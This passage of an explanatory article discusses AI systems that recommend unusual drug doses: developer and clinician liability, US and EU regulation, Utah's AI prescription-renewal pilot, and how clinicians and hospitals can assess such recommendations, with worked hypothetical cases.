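Real cases may soon provide better evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. A claim does not establish fault, and the article does not suggest that these claims involved unsupported doses. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it.

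### When the developer might be liable

An injured patient might also sue the company that made the software. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) start from the learned intermediary doctrine, a rule that US courts developed for drug manufacturers. Under this rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor about a drug's risks need not also warn the patient. The doctor, who knows the patient, is expected to pass on the relevant risks.

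If software advises a doctor, who then decides on the treatment, the same rule may protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient, but the doctor could still be sued for malpractice. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, the reason for protecting the developer disappears because no doctor is involved. Etkin and Joralemon say the law on what developers owe such patients is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal court allowed a case to proceed on the basis that a chatbot can be a product with a defective design, but the parties settled before an appeal court could review the ruling.

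The doctrine assumes that the doctor can judge the risks, which is doubtful when a model has learned the dose from data. A doctor who is warned that a drug can damage the kidneys knows what to look for, but one who is warned that a dose may reflect unmeasured confounding has no way to check the training data during a consultation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) raises a similar objection about language models that invent convincing evidence, since the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect the error. If a developer knows how few patients received a recommended dose and does not disclose it, suing the developer seems more reasonable than suing a doctor who could not have known.

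Etkin and Joralemon also argue that doctors may have a duty to ask patients about advice from chatbots. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medicines because of it. Doctors already have to ask which medicines a patient takes, but that question can miss a drug the patient stopped on a chatbot's advice, or one they are thinking of starting, such as a heartburn drug they read might help against cancer. Etkin and Joralemon recommend asking a short question about chatbots at intake and recording in writing why the doctor accepts or rejects a chatbot's advice. They add that doctors might eventually be at fault for failing to consult a good AI system.

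### Software that US regulators do not review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. The head of the FDA presented the January revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it mostly clarifies existing policy. The guidance interprets a binding statute but is not itself legally binding.

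To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or published studies.
- It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and so avoid relying primarily on them.

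The sepsis systems would fail these conditions for several reasons. The FDA considers a professional making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the last condition. Advice to start vasopressin this hour is also a specific instruction rather than a list of options. The data could also disqualify the systems, because the guidance treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. To sell the AI Clinician or the vasopressin system, a company would therefore have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

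A system that helps with slower decisions has a better chance of meeting the guidance. An example is software that gives an oncologist a list of options and includes omeprazole because cancer patients who took it lived longer. The guidance accepts AI as a method if the developer describes in plain language how the system works, which patients the data came from and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also tell the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. A developer could do all this even if nobody can explain biologically why patients who took the drug lived longer.

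Other passages in the guidance count against the omeprazole suggestion. The information behind a recommendation should come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, approved labels and peer-reviewed studies. In one example, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies can be exempt, but all the drugs are approved for the patient's type of cancer, and the doctor can open the full report of each study. In another example, software that predicts heart disease loses its favourable treatment when it adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction.

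Whether a pattern found only in data can pass depends on what it means to review the basis of a recommendation. It can pass if review means that a doctor can read how many patients took omeprazole, how long they lived and which differences the analysts adjusted for. But this information cannot rule out unmeasured confounding, so a doctor who reviews it still may not know whether the recommendation is correct. The more natural reading of the guidance is that a pattern without independent support would usually fail, because its meaning is not yet well understood. Publication complicates this, because software could cite a peer-reviewed study such as the cancer screen by Wu and colleagues, even though the researchers offered their results only as hypotheses.

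Software that gives a single recommendation would normally count as directing the doctor, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that recommends an unsupported dose is unlikely to qualify, because the standard dose is almost always an appropriate alternative.

The exemption rests on the assumption that doctors who can see the reasons for a recommendation will judge it for themselves. The guidance acknowledges that automation bias may stop them from doing so. The sepsis experiments described earlier also cast doubt on the assumption, because an explanation made no measurable difference to the doses doctors chose. A company can meet the exemption's condition on explanation by providing the information, whether or not doctors use it. Exempt software also reaches the market without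 the FDA checking that its advice helps patients. Regulating the software as a device offers more protection, but few approved AI devices have been tested in prospective trials.

### European rules

European law has no similar exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it to inform decisions about an individual patient's treatment. Such software falls in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, unless a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient (class IIb) or cause death or irreversible damage (class III). Software that recommends vasopressor doses would probably belong in class III. For all three classes, the maker must supply clinical evidence and an independent body must assess the device.

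A device that needs such an assessment and relies on AI is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. These duties are broader than the American condition because they also apply to urgent decisions. They still do not make an unsupported dose any easier to judge, so a doctor can override a recommendation without knowing whether doing so is right.

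The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The device rules already apply, so dosing software is still regulated during the delay.

The EU is also extending product liability to software, which would let injured patients bring a claim against a developer without proving negligence. *Beyond Automation* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on how each country writes the rules into national law. It also cautions that courts must assess product defects and medical negligence separately. If a system recommends a harmful dose that no doctor could have recognised as wrong, the product may be defective even though the doctor was not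 negligent. If a doctor follows a recommendation for a fivefold overdose of vasopressor, the product could be defective and the doctor negligent.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state runs it in a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes certain rules while a company tests a product. Etkin and Joralemon note that the pilot covers only drugs on a fixed list and excludes controlled substances, such as opioids.

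The AI system in Utah's pilot renews prescriptions that a clinician has already chosen. It may not modify a patient's treatment, so it cannot recommend a new drug or an unusual dose. This removes the danger of an unsupported recommendation, but other risks remain. For example, a dose that was right last year may be too high for a patient whose kidneys have since deteriorated, and a doctor might have noticed the change at a renewal visit. Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* that physicians warned of risks to patients when the pilot began. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed model for regulation.

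*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot as part of a shift from AI that advises on medicines to AI that prescribes them. It also discusses H.R. 238, a bill in the US Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved the system. The bill is not limited to renewals. If such a system could also choose doses from patterns in patient records, no clinician would be there to question an unusual dose, and there would be no doctor's decision to which the malpractice rules described above could apply.

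## How a clinician can assess a recommendation the literature does not support

A clinician may have only a few minutes to decide whether to follow an unfamiliar recommendation. It helps to know what could justify acting on a recommendation nobody can explain before considering what to check.

### Can a good record replace an explanation?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that a system's proven accuracy can be enough to justify using it, even if no one can explain its recommendations. Medicine already relies on treatments adopted before anyone understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until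 trials showed this was false. London concluded that hospitals should test a system on a specific task, compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, and use it only for that task.

The opposing view is that clinicians need reasons, or at least a mechanism, to notice when a rule no longer applies. For example, a doctor who knows that the kidneys clear metformin can predict that an ordinary dose may build up dangerously in someone with kidney failure, even if no trial included such a patient. The doctor could not predict this from a system's average record, even an excellent one.

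Software that explains a model's output afterwards only partly meets this need. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports Babic and colleagues' objection that the explanation comes from a simpler function that approximates the model, while the opaque model still makes the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and justify their decisions. An approximation can expose some mistakes, such as a dose based mainly on an implausible blood result, but like the AI Clinician's explanations, it does not show why a recommended dose would help the patient.

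London's argument doesn't justify acting on an unsupported dose, because the system has no proven accuracy at choosing such doses. Doctors could see that people who took aspirin felt less pain, but the evidence for a dose learned from records is usually an estimate based on patients whose doctors chose their treatment for other reasons. Even accurate predictions would not be enough. London discusses a model that correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their risk was lower because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that acted on the prediction by giving them less care could have killed some of them.

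### Treating the system as a colleague who disagrees

Another approach is to compare the system to a colleague who disagrees. *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) describes a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer and are about equally confident. Grote and Berens write that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", since several experts' opinions probably went into training and validating it. They also warn that doctors lose authority when they cannot tell how reliable an opaque system is.

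The reason for deferring does not apply to a dose learned from outcomes. Experts can label images of skin cancer, but no expert labeled the dosing system's unusual dose as correct, and most doctors in its records chose a different one. *The Deception of Certainty* treats it as a worst case when an output contradicts established knowledge like this and nobody can validate it.

How much weight the advice deserves depends on how often the system recommends unusual doses for patients who would benefit from them and for patients who would not. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 5% chance that an unusual dose is better for a patient than the standard one. If the system recommends such doses for 80% of the patients who would benefit and 20% of those who would not, its recommendation raises the probability to about 17%. If it recommends them equally often in both groups, the probability stays at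 5%. Without a trial, the doctor cannot know which kind of system this is. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, notes that two doctors who disagree can at least explain their reasoning and look for each other's errors.

In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. A doctor can proceed if the system confirms their diagnosis, but may need to ask another doctor to break the tie if it doesn't. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand object that doctors have as much of a duty to justify a decision when the system agrees with them as when it disagrees.

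A rule that a second doctor must agree would usually block an unsupported dose, even when the dose is a real discovery, because both doctors have read the same guidelines. The second doctor can help more by checking for a specific problem, such as a sign of fluid overload that the system could not detect.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues that a doctor who disagrees with an AI system should not always defer to it, always overrule it or always ask a second doctor. In the paper's hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has bled from the gut before. The AI system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Asking a second doctor could cause a dangerous delay or produce a third opinion. The paper suggests that the doctor might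 use the system's advice to reconsider and settle on a short course of the drug.

That compromise is reasonable because a short course is already an accepted option, and because the imagined system has performed about as well as doctors over five years of use. Compromise is riskier with an untested dose, because halfway between a standard dose and five times that dose is still three times the standard.

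When a doctor and a system disagree, as in this case, the doctor should find out why. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or value the possible outcomes differently. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any standard procedure could resolve every such disagreement, but clinicians can still look for the cause step by step, starting with quick checks that may settle the matter.

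### Check the source and the inputs

Before looking at the system's advice, the clinician should write down the treatment they would give and why. Kempt and Nagel warn that a clinician who sees the advice first could construct reasoning to fit it.

A clinician can start by checking where the recommendation came from, because a language model may have misread a paper or invented a dose rather than discovered something new. This matters because many clinicians use OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions with citations. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that OpenEvidence had 703,265 active users in June 2026, according to a study with three co-authors from the company. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, where surgeons may be less likely to recognise a wrong dose.

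Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested the tool with specific questions about drug treatment. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that the tool made mistakes in dosing a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that did not apply. *Article of Interest* (WHSLA, 2026), a library association's notice about the study, says that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how AI tools summarise their sources. The individual examples above do not show how often such errors occur.

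A clinician needs to check that a cited paper supports the recommendation, not only that it exists. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations from the tool and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the papers supported its answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a model that recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type, and cited a source that covered only the newer biphasic type. The recommended 360 joules is nonetheless a usual setting for monophasic machines, so advice can be right even when its citation does not support it.

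The clinician should open the cited paper and look for the same drug, dose, units, route and kind of patient, then check the label or ask a pharmacist. OpenEvidence (2026) now grades the quality of the evidence it cites, but a high-quality trial of one dose does not justify a much larger one. Asking another chatbot is a poor substitute for these checks. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity found many dosing errors in general-purpose models, although Doximity was promoting its own dose-checking tool.

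If the system learned the dose from patient records, there may be no paper to consult. The clinician can next check whether the data it used match the patient. Differences in units are a common source of error. Some hospitals state norepinephrine doses as the pure drug and others as its tartrate salt, which weighs about twice as much, so a dose of 0.2 stated as the pure drug is about 0.4 stated as the salt.

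The data behind a recommendation may also be missing important facts. In a hypothetical case in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, software uses data from a glucose monitor to recommend more long-acting insulin. The patient's doctor advises against it because of recent episodes of low blood sugar that the data did not capture.

After correcting an error, the clinician should run the system again, since the unusual recommendation may disappear. The clinician can also change an uncertain input slightly. If a change no larger than the measurement error produces a very different dose, neither dose deserves much trust.

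### Ask about the patients behind the advice

The clinician or hospital should then ask the developer how many patients with a similar condition received this treatment at a similar dose, at how many hospitals, and what happened to them. A database of 50,000 people is little help if only four of them received a similar dose. If the analysis weighted patients unequally, the effective sample size is more informative than the number of similar patients.

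Small numbers can hide serious harm. If n patients received a dose and none was seriously harmed, the highest harm rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of the 12 patients who received a dose had a particular adverse event, the true rate of that event could still be as high as 22% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). For 300 patients, the limit is 1%. If the developer cannot say how many patients have received the dose, the clinician should assume that hardly anyone has.

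If there are enough similar patients, the next concern is confounding. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac, 2026), a review of drugs for a common heart rhythm disorder, distinguishes three kinds of model. A prognostic model predicts how a patient will do under the care they receive. A safety model predicts the harm from a particular drug. A comparative causal model estimates how the same patient would do on different treatments. Only a comparative model could guide the choice of drug, and the review found no validated evidence for using one to do so. A developer who cannot explain how the system compared treatments may be presenting a prediction as treatment advice.

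Clinicians can also use what they know about treatment decisions to work out which patients on their ward would get this drug or dose, and why. They can then check whether the data included that reason and whether the analysts used negative controls to test for bias.

### Consider the drug and the cost of waiting

A treatment that helped similar patients can still be wrong for this one. For a drug given continuously, the concentration in the blood eventually settles at

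C = dose rate / clearance,

where clearance measures how quickly the body removes the drug. Suppose a system recommends 20% more than the usual dose for a patient who clears the drug half as fast as most people. The concentration will be 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 times the usual level, so a modest increase in dose becomes a large increase in exposure.

Clinicians also need to check for interactions. Some drugs for heart rhythm lengthen the QT interval, and Scridon and colleagues list factors that make this more dangerous, including low potassium, a slow heartbeat, poor kidney function and other drugs with the same effect. A pharmacist can often spot such a combination quickly. Knowing how a drug works is more useful for ruling a treatment out than for justifying it, because a known danger can be reason enough to refuse, but a plausible benefit may not exist, as happened with radical mastectomy.

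Finally, the clinician has to compare the possible benefit with the possible harm. Suppose that the unusual dose raises the patient's chance of survival by B if the system is right and lowers it by H if the system is wrong. If p is the probability that the system is right, the dose is worth giving only if

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H).

If B is 4 percentage points and H is 8, p must be above 67%. If staff could detect a problem early enough to avoid half the harm, H would fall to 4 and the threshold to 50%. The 17% in the earlier example is well below both thresholds.

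Clinicians will rarely know these numbers precisely, but the formula shows why a reversible treatment needs less evidence than an irreversible one. It also supports waiting when the standard treatment is working, because the unusual dose would add little benefit and waiting an hour may reveal whether the patient needs anything more. If the standard treatment is failing, B may be larger and delay may be fatal.

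### An unusual vasopressin dose

A hypothetical 66-year-old man has septic shock from pneumonia. The monitor shows a mean blood pressure of 59 mmHg, and he is receiving norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. His doctor writes down a plan to raise the norepinephrine to 0.15. The system instead recommends adding vasopressin at 0.08 units per minute.

| Check | What the doctor finds |
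|---|---|
| Source | The system learned the dose from hospital records. The highest doses in VASST and VANISH were 0.03 and 0.06. |
| Inputs | The pressure sensor was 10 cm too high and read about 7 too low. The true pressure is 66, but the system still recommends 0.08. |
| Similar patients | Nine patients received more than 0.06, and eight survived. |
| Confounding | Seven of the nine were recovering from heart surgery, and their shock had a different cause. |
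| Pharmacology | High doses can cut off blood flow to the fingers and bowel. This patient already has narrowed arteries in his legs. |
| Reversibility and monitoring | The drug wears off soon after staff stop it, but dead tissue does not recover. Staff can watch his fingers but not his bowel. |
| Cost of waiting | His pressure is just above the usual target of 65, and a nurse can raise the norepinephrine within minutes. |

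The doctor should decline the dose. Eight survivors out of nine is compatible with a true survival rate as low as 52%, and most of those patients did not have septic shock. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the doctor and the system can both be wrong. Here the sensor error also affected the doctor's own plan, since a patient with a pressure of 66 may not need more norepinephrine.

A doctor who rejects the 0.08 dose still has to decide whether to start vasopressin. Adding it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.10 is early but within current American practice. If the patient's shock worsens, the doctor could discuss starting vasopressin at the usual dose of 0.03. If the hospital is in a trial of when to add the drug, the timing should follow the trial's protocol.

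Suppose that by midnight the norepinephrine dose has reached 0.8, and vasopressin at 0.03 and a steroid have not restored his blood pressure. Waiting has become dangerous, so the doctor should consult a senior colleague immediately. The doctor should describe the patient before mentioning the system's dose, so that the colleague can form an independent opinion. They might agree to raise vasopressin above 0.03 because accepted treatment has failed. If so, they should first decide what would make them stop, then raise the dose in small steps while checking his fingers, abdomen and lactate. A limit of 0.06 would be easier to defend than the system's 0.08 because the VANISH trial used it.

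### A heartburn drug for lung cancer

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman takes erlotinib tablets for lung cancer. She does not have heartburn, but an AI system recommends omeprazole because cancer patients who took it lived longer.

The recommendation comes from the cancer screen by Wu and colleagues, who offered their signals only as hypotheses. Immortal time bias could explain the omeprazole signal. Thousands of patients had taken omeprazole, but that is little reassurance for this patient because the system cannot provide her doctor with the number who had lung cancer and were also taking erlotinib.

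Erlotinib needs stomach acid to dissolve properly, and omeprazole suppresses acid. According to erlotinib's US label, omeprazole reduced total exposure to erlotinib by 46%, and patients should avoid the combination if possible. The doctor should decline the recommendation because omeprazole could weaken a treatment with proven benefit. A doctor could not see this danger in records averaged over many cancers and treatments.

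The decision would be harder if her cancer drug did not interact with omeprazole, because omeprazole is cheap and usually safe, and might seem worth taking for even a small chance of a longer life. However, most signals of this kind are false, and a familiar substance can cause unexpected harm. For example, people who ate more foods rich in beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A, had lower rates of lung cancer, but in a large trial of people at high risk of the disease, those who took beta-carotene with vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who took a placebo.

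Monitoring would not help her doctor much, because nobody could tell how long she would have lived without omeprazole. The best course is to refer her to a trial if one exists, and otherwise not to prescribe omeprazole. If she later develops heartburn, her doctor can prescribe it for that.

Close monitoring is a better option when a test can show whether a dose is working before it does lasting harm. Suppose a system recommends 11 mg of warfarin a day for a patient whose blood still clots too quickly on 8 mg. If the patient is taking the tablets correctly and no interaction explains the result, the doctor can raise the dose in steps and repeat the INR every few days, adjusting to a well-established target even though the final dose may be unusual.

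### What the hospital has to do

A doctor treating a patient in shock has no time to ask a developer how many patients received the recommended dose. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* warns that clinicians under time pressure may accept an AI system's output without analysing it properly. The hospital should therefore obtain the patient counts and the results of bias tests in advance, display them beside each recommendation, and block doses that too few patients have received.

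Assessment should begin with silent evaluation, in which the system runs on live patients' data but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. This can reveal how often data arrive late, how often the system recommends unusual doses, and whether local patients differ from those in its training data. Senior clinicians can then review the most extreme recommendations. If they find no dangerous ones among 300 patients, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 1%. Silent evaluation also cannot show which dose is better.

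The next stage is a small supervised trial in which clinicians approve every dose, the software enforces a maximum dose, and an independent committee can stop the study. If that goes well, a larger randomised trial can test whether the advice helps patients. Investigators can learn more from the same number of patients by randomising only those for whom the system's recommendation differs from the doctor's.

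Suppose doctors and the system disagree about 20% of patients, and following the system would lower mortality in that group from 40% to 35%. A trial of all patients would need about 75,000 people to detect the resulting difference of one percentage point. A trial restricted to disagreements would need about 2,900, whom investigators could find by screening about 15,000. Each doctor would have to record a treatment plan before seeing the system's advice.

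For some long-term conditions, a clinician can test the recommended drug in a single patient with an n-of-1 trial. The patient takes the drug for one period and a placebo for another, in random order and without knowing which is which, then repeats the pair several times. If the drug is no better than the placebo, the chance that the patient feels better on the drug in all of five pairs is 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

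The SAMSON trial, published in 2020, used this approach in 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects. Their average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on a statin, so most of the extra symptoms could not have come from the drug itself. The method works only if the condition is stable and the effect appears and wears off fairly quickly. A clinician could use it to test an unexpected drug for chronic pain, but not a vasopressor dose in septic shock or a drug that might prolong life.

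Hospitals should also publish their findings in enough detail for others to judge them. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers early studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. Under this guideline, investigators should report how users responded to the advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the system changed during the study. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for randomised trials. Its requirements include the software version, how investigators handled missing or poor data, and how the output contributed to decisions. Following these guidelines makes a study easier to assess but does not strengthen its evidence.

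After introducing the system, the hospital needs a log of every recommendation, with the data behind it, the software version, what the clinician did and why, and any harm that followed. Individual clinicians treat too few patients to notice most problems. Suppose an unusual dose raises the rate of a complication from 5% to 10%. A doctor who gives it to 20 patients a year would expect two cases instead of one, which could easily be bad luck. A group of hospitals that gives it to 2,000 patients would see about 200 instead of 100.

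The hospital can also learn from the advice doctors reject. If doctors keep rejecting extra fluid because patients already look swollen, the system probably lacks data on fluid overload. But if death rates differ between patients whose doctors accepted the advice and those whose doctors rejected it, the hospital should not attribute the difference to the system, because doctors may reject advice more often for sicker patients.

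### Consent

A patient who is offered an unsupported treatment should know that it departs from usual care, that software suggested it, and how little evidence supports it. The doctor should also explain the standard alternative, the main risks, and how staff will watch for harm. Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreement between the doctor and the system can itself create a duty to be open with the patient.

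The conversation may also reveal that the system is optimising for the wrong goal. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that most algorithms choose the treatment that maximises life expectancy, while a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain. In the blood clot case, the patient was worried about bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners, and that concern would still matter however accurate the system became.

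Patients in septic shock are often too ill to discuss treatment. Doctors can usually give urgent care without their consent, or consult a relative or legal representative, depending on local law. Treating without the patient's consent is easier to justify for an accepted treatment than for an untested dose, because the patient would probably have agreed to standard care. A hospital that gives the dose to find out whether it works is doing research and needs approval from an ethics committee. Many countries allow emergency trials to enrol patients without prior consent under strict conditions, and often require investigators to seek consent as soon as possible afterwards.
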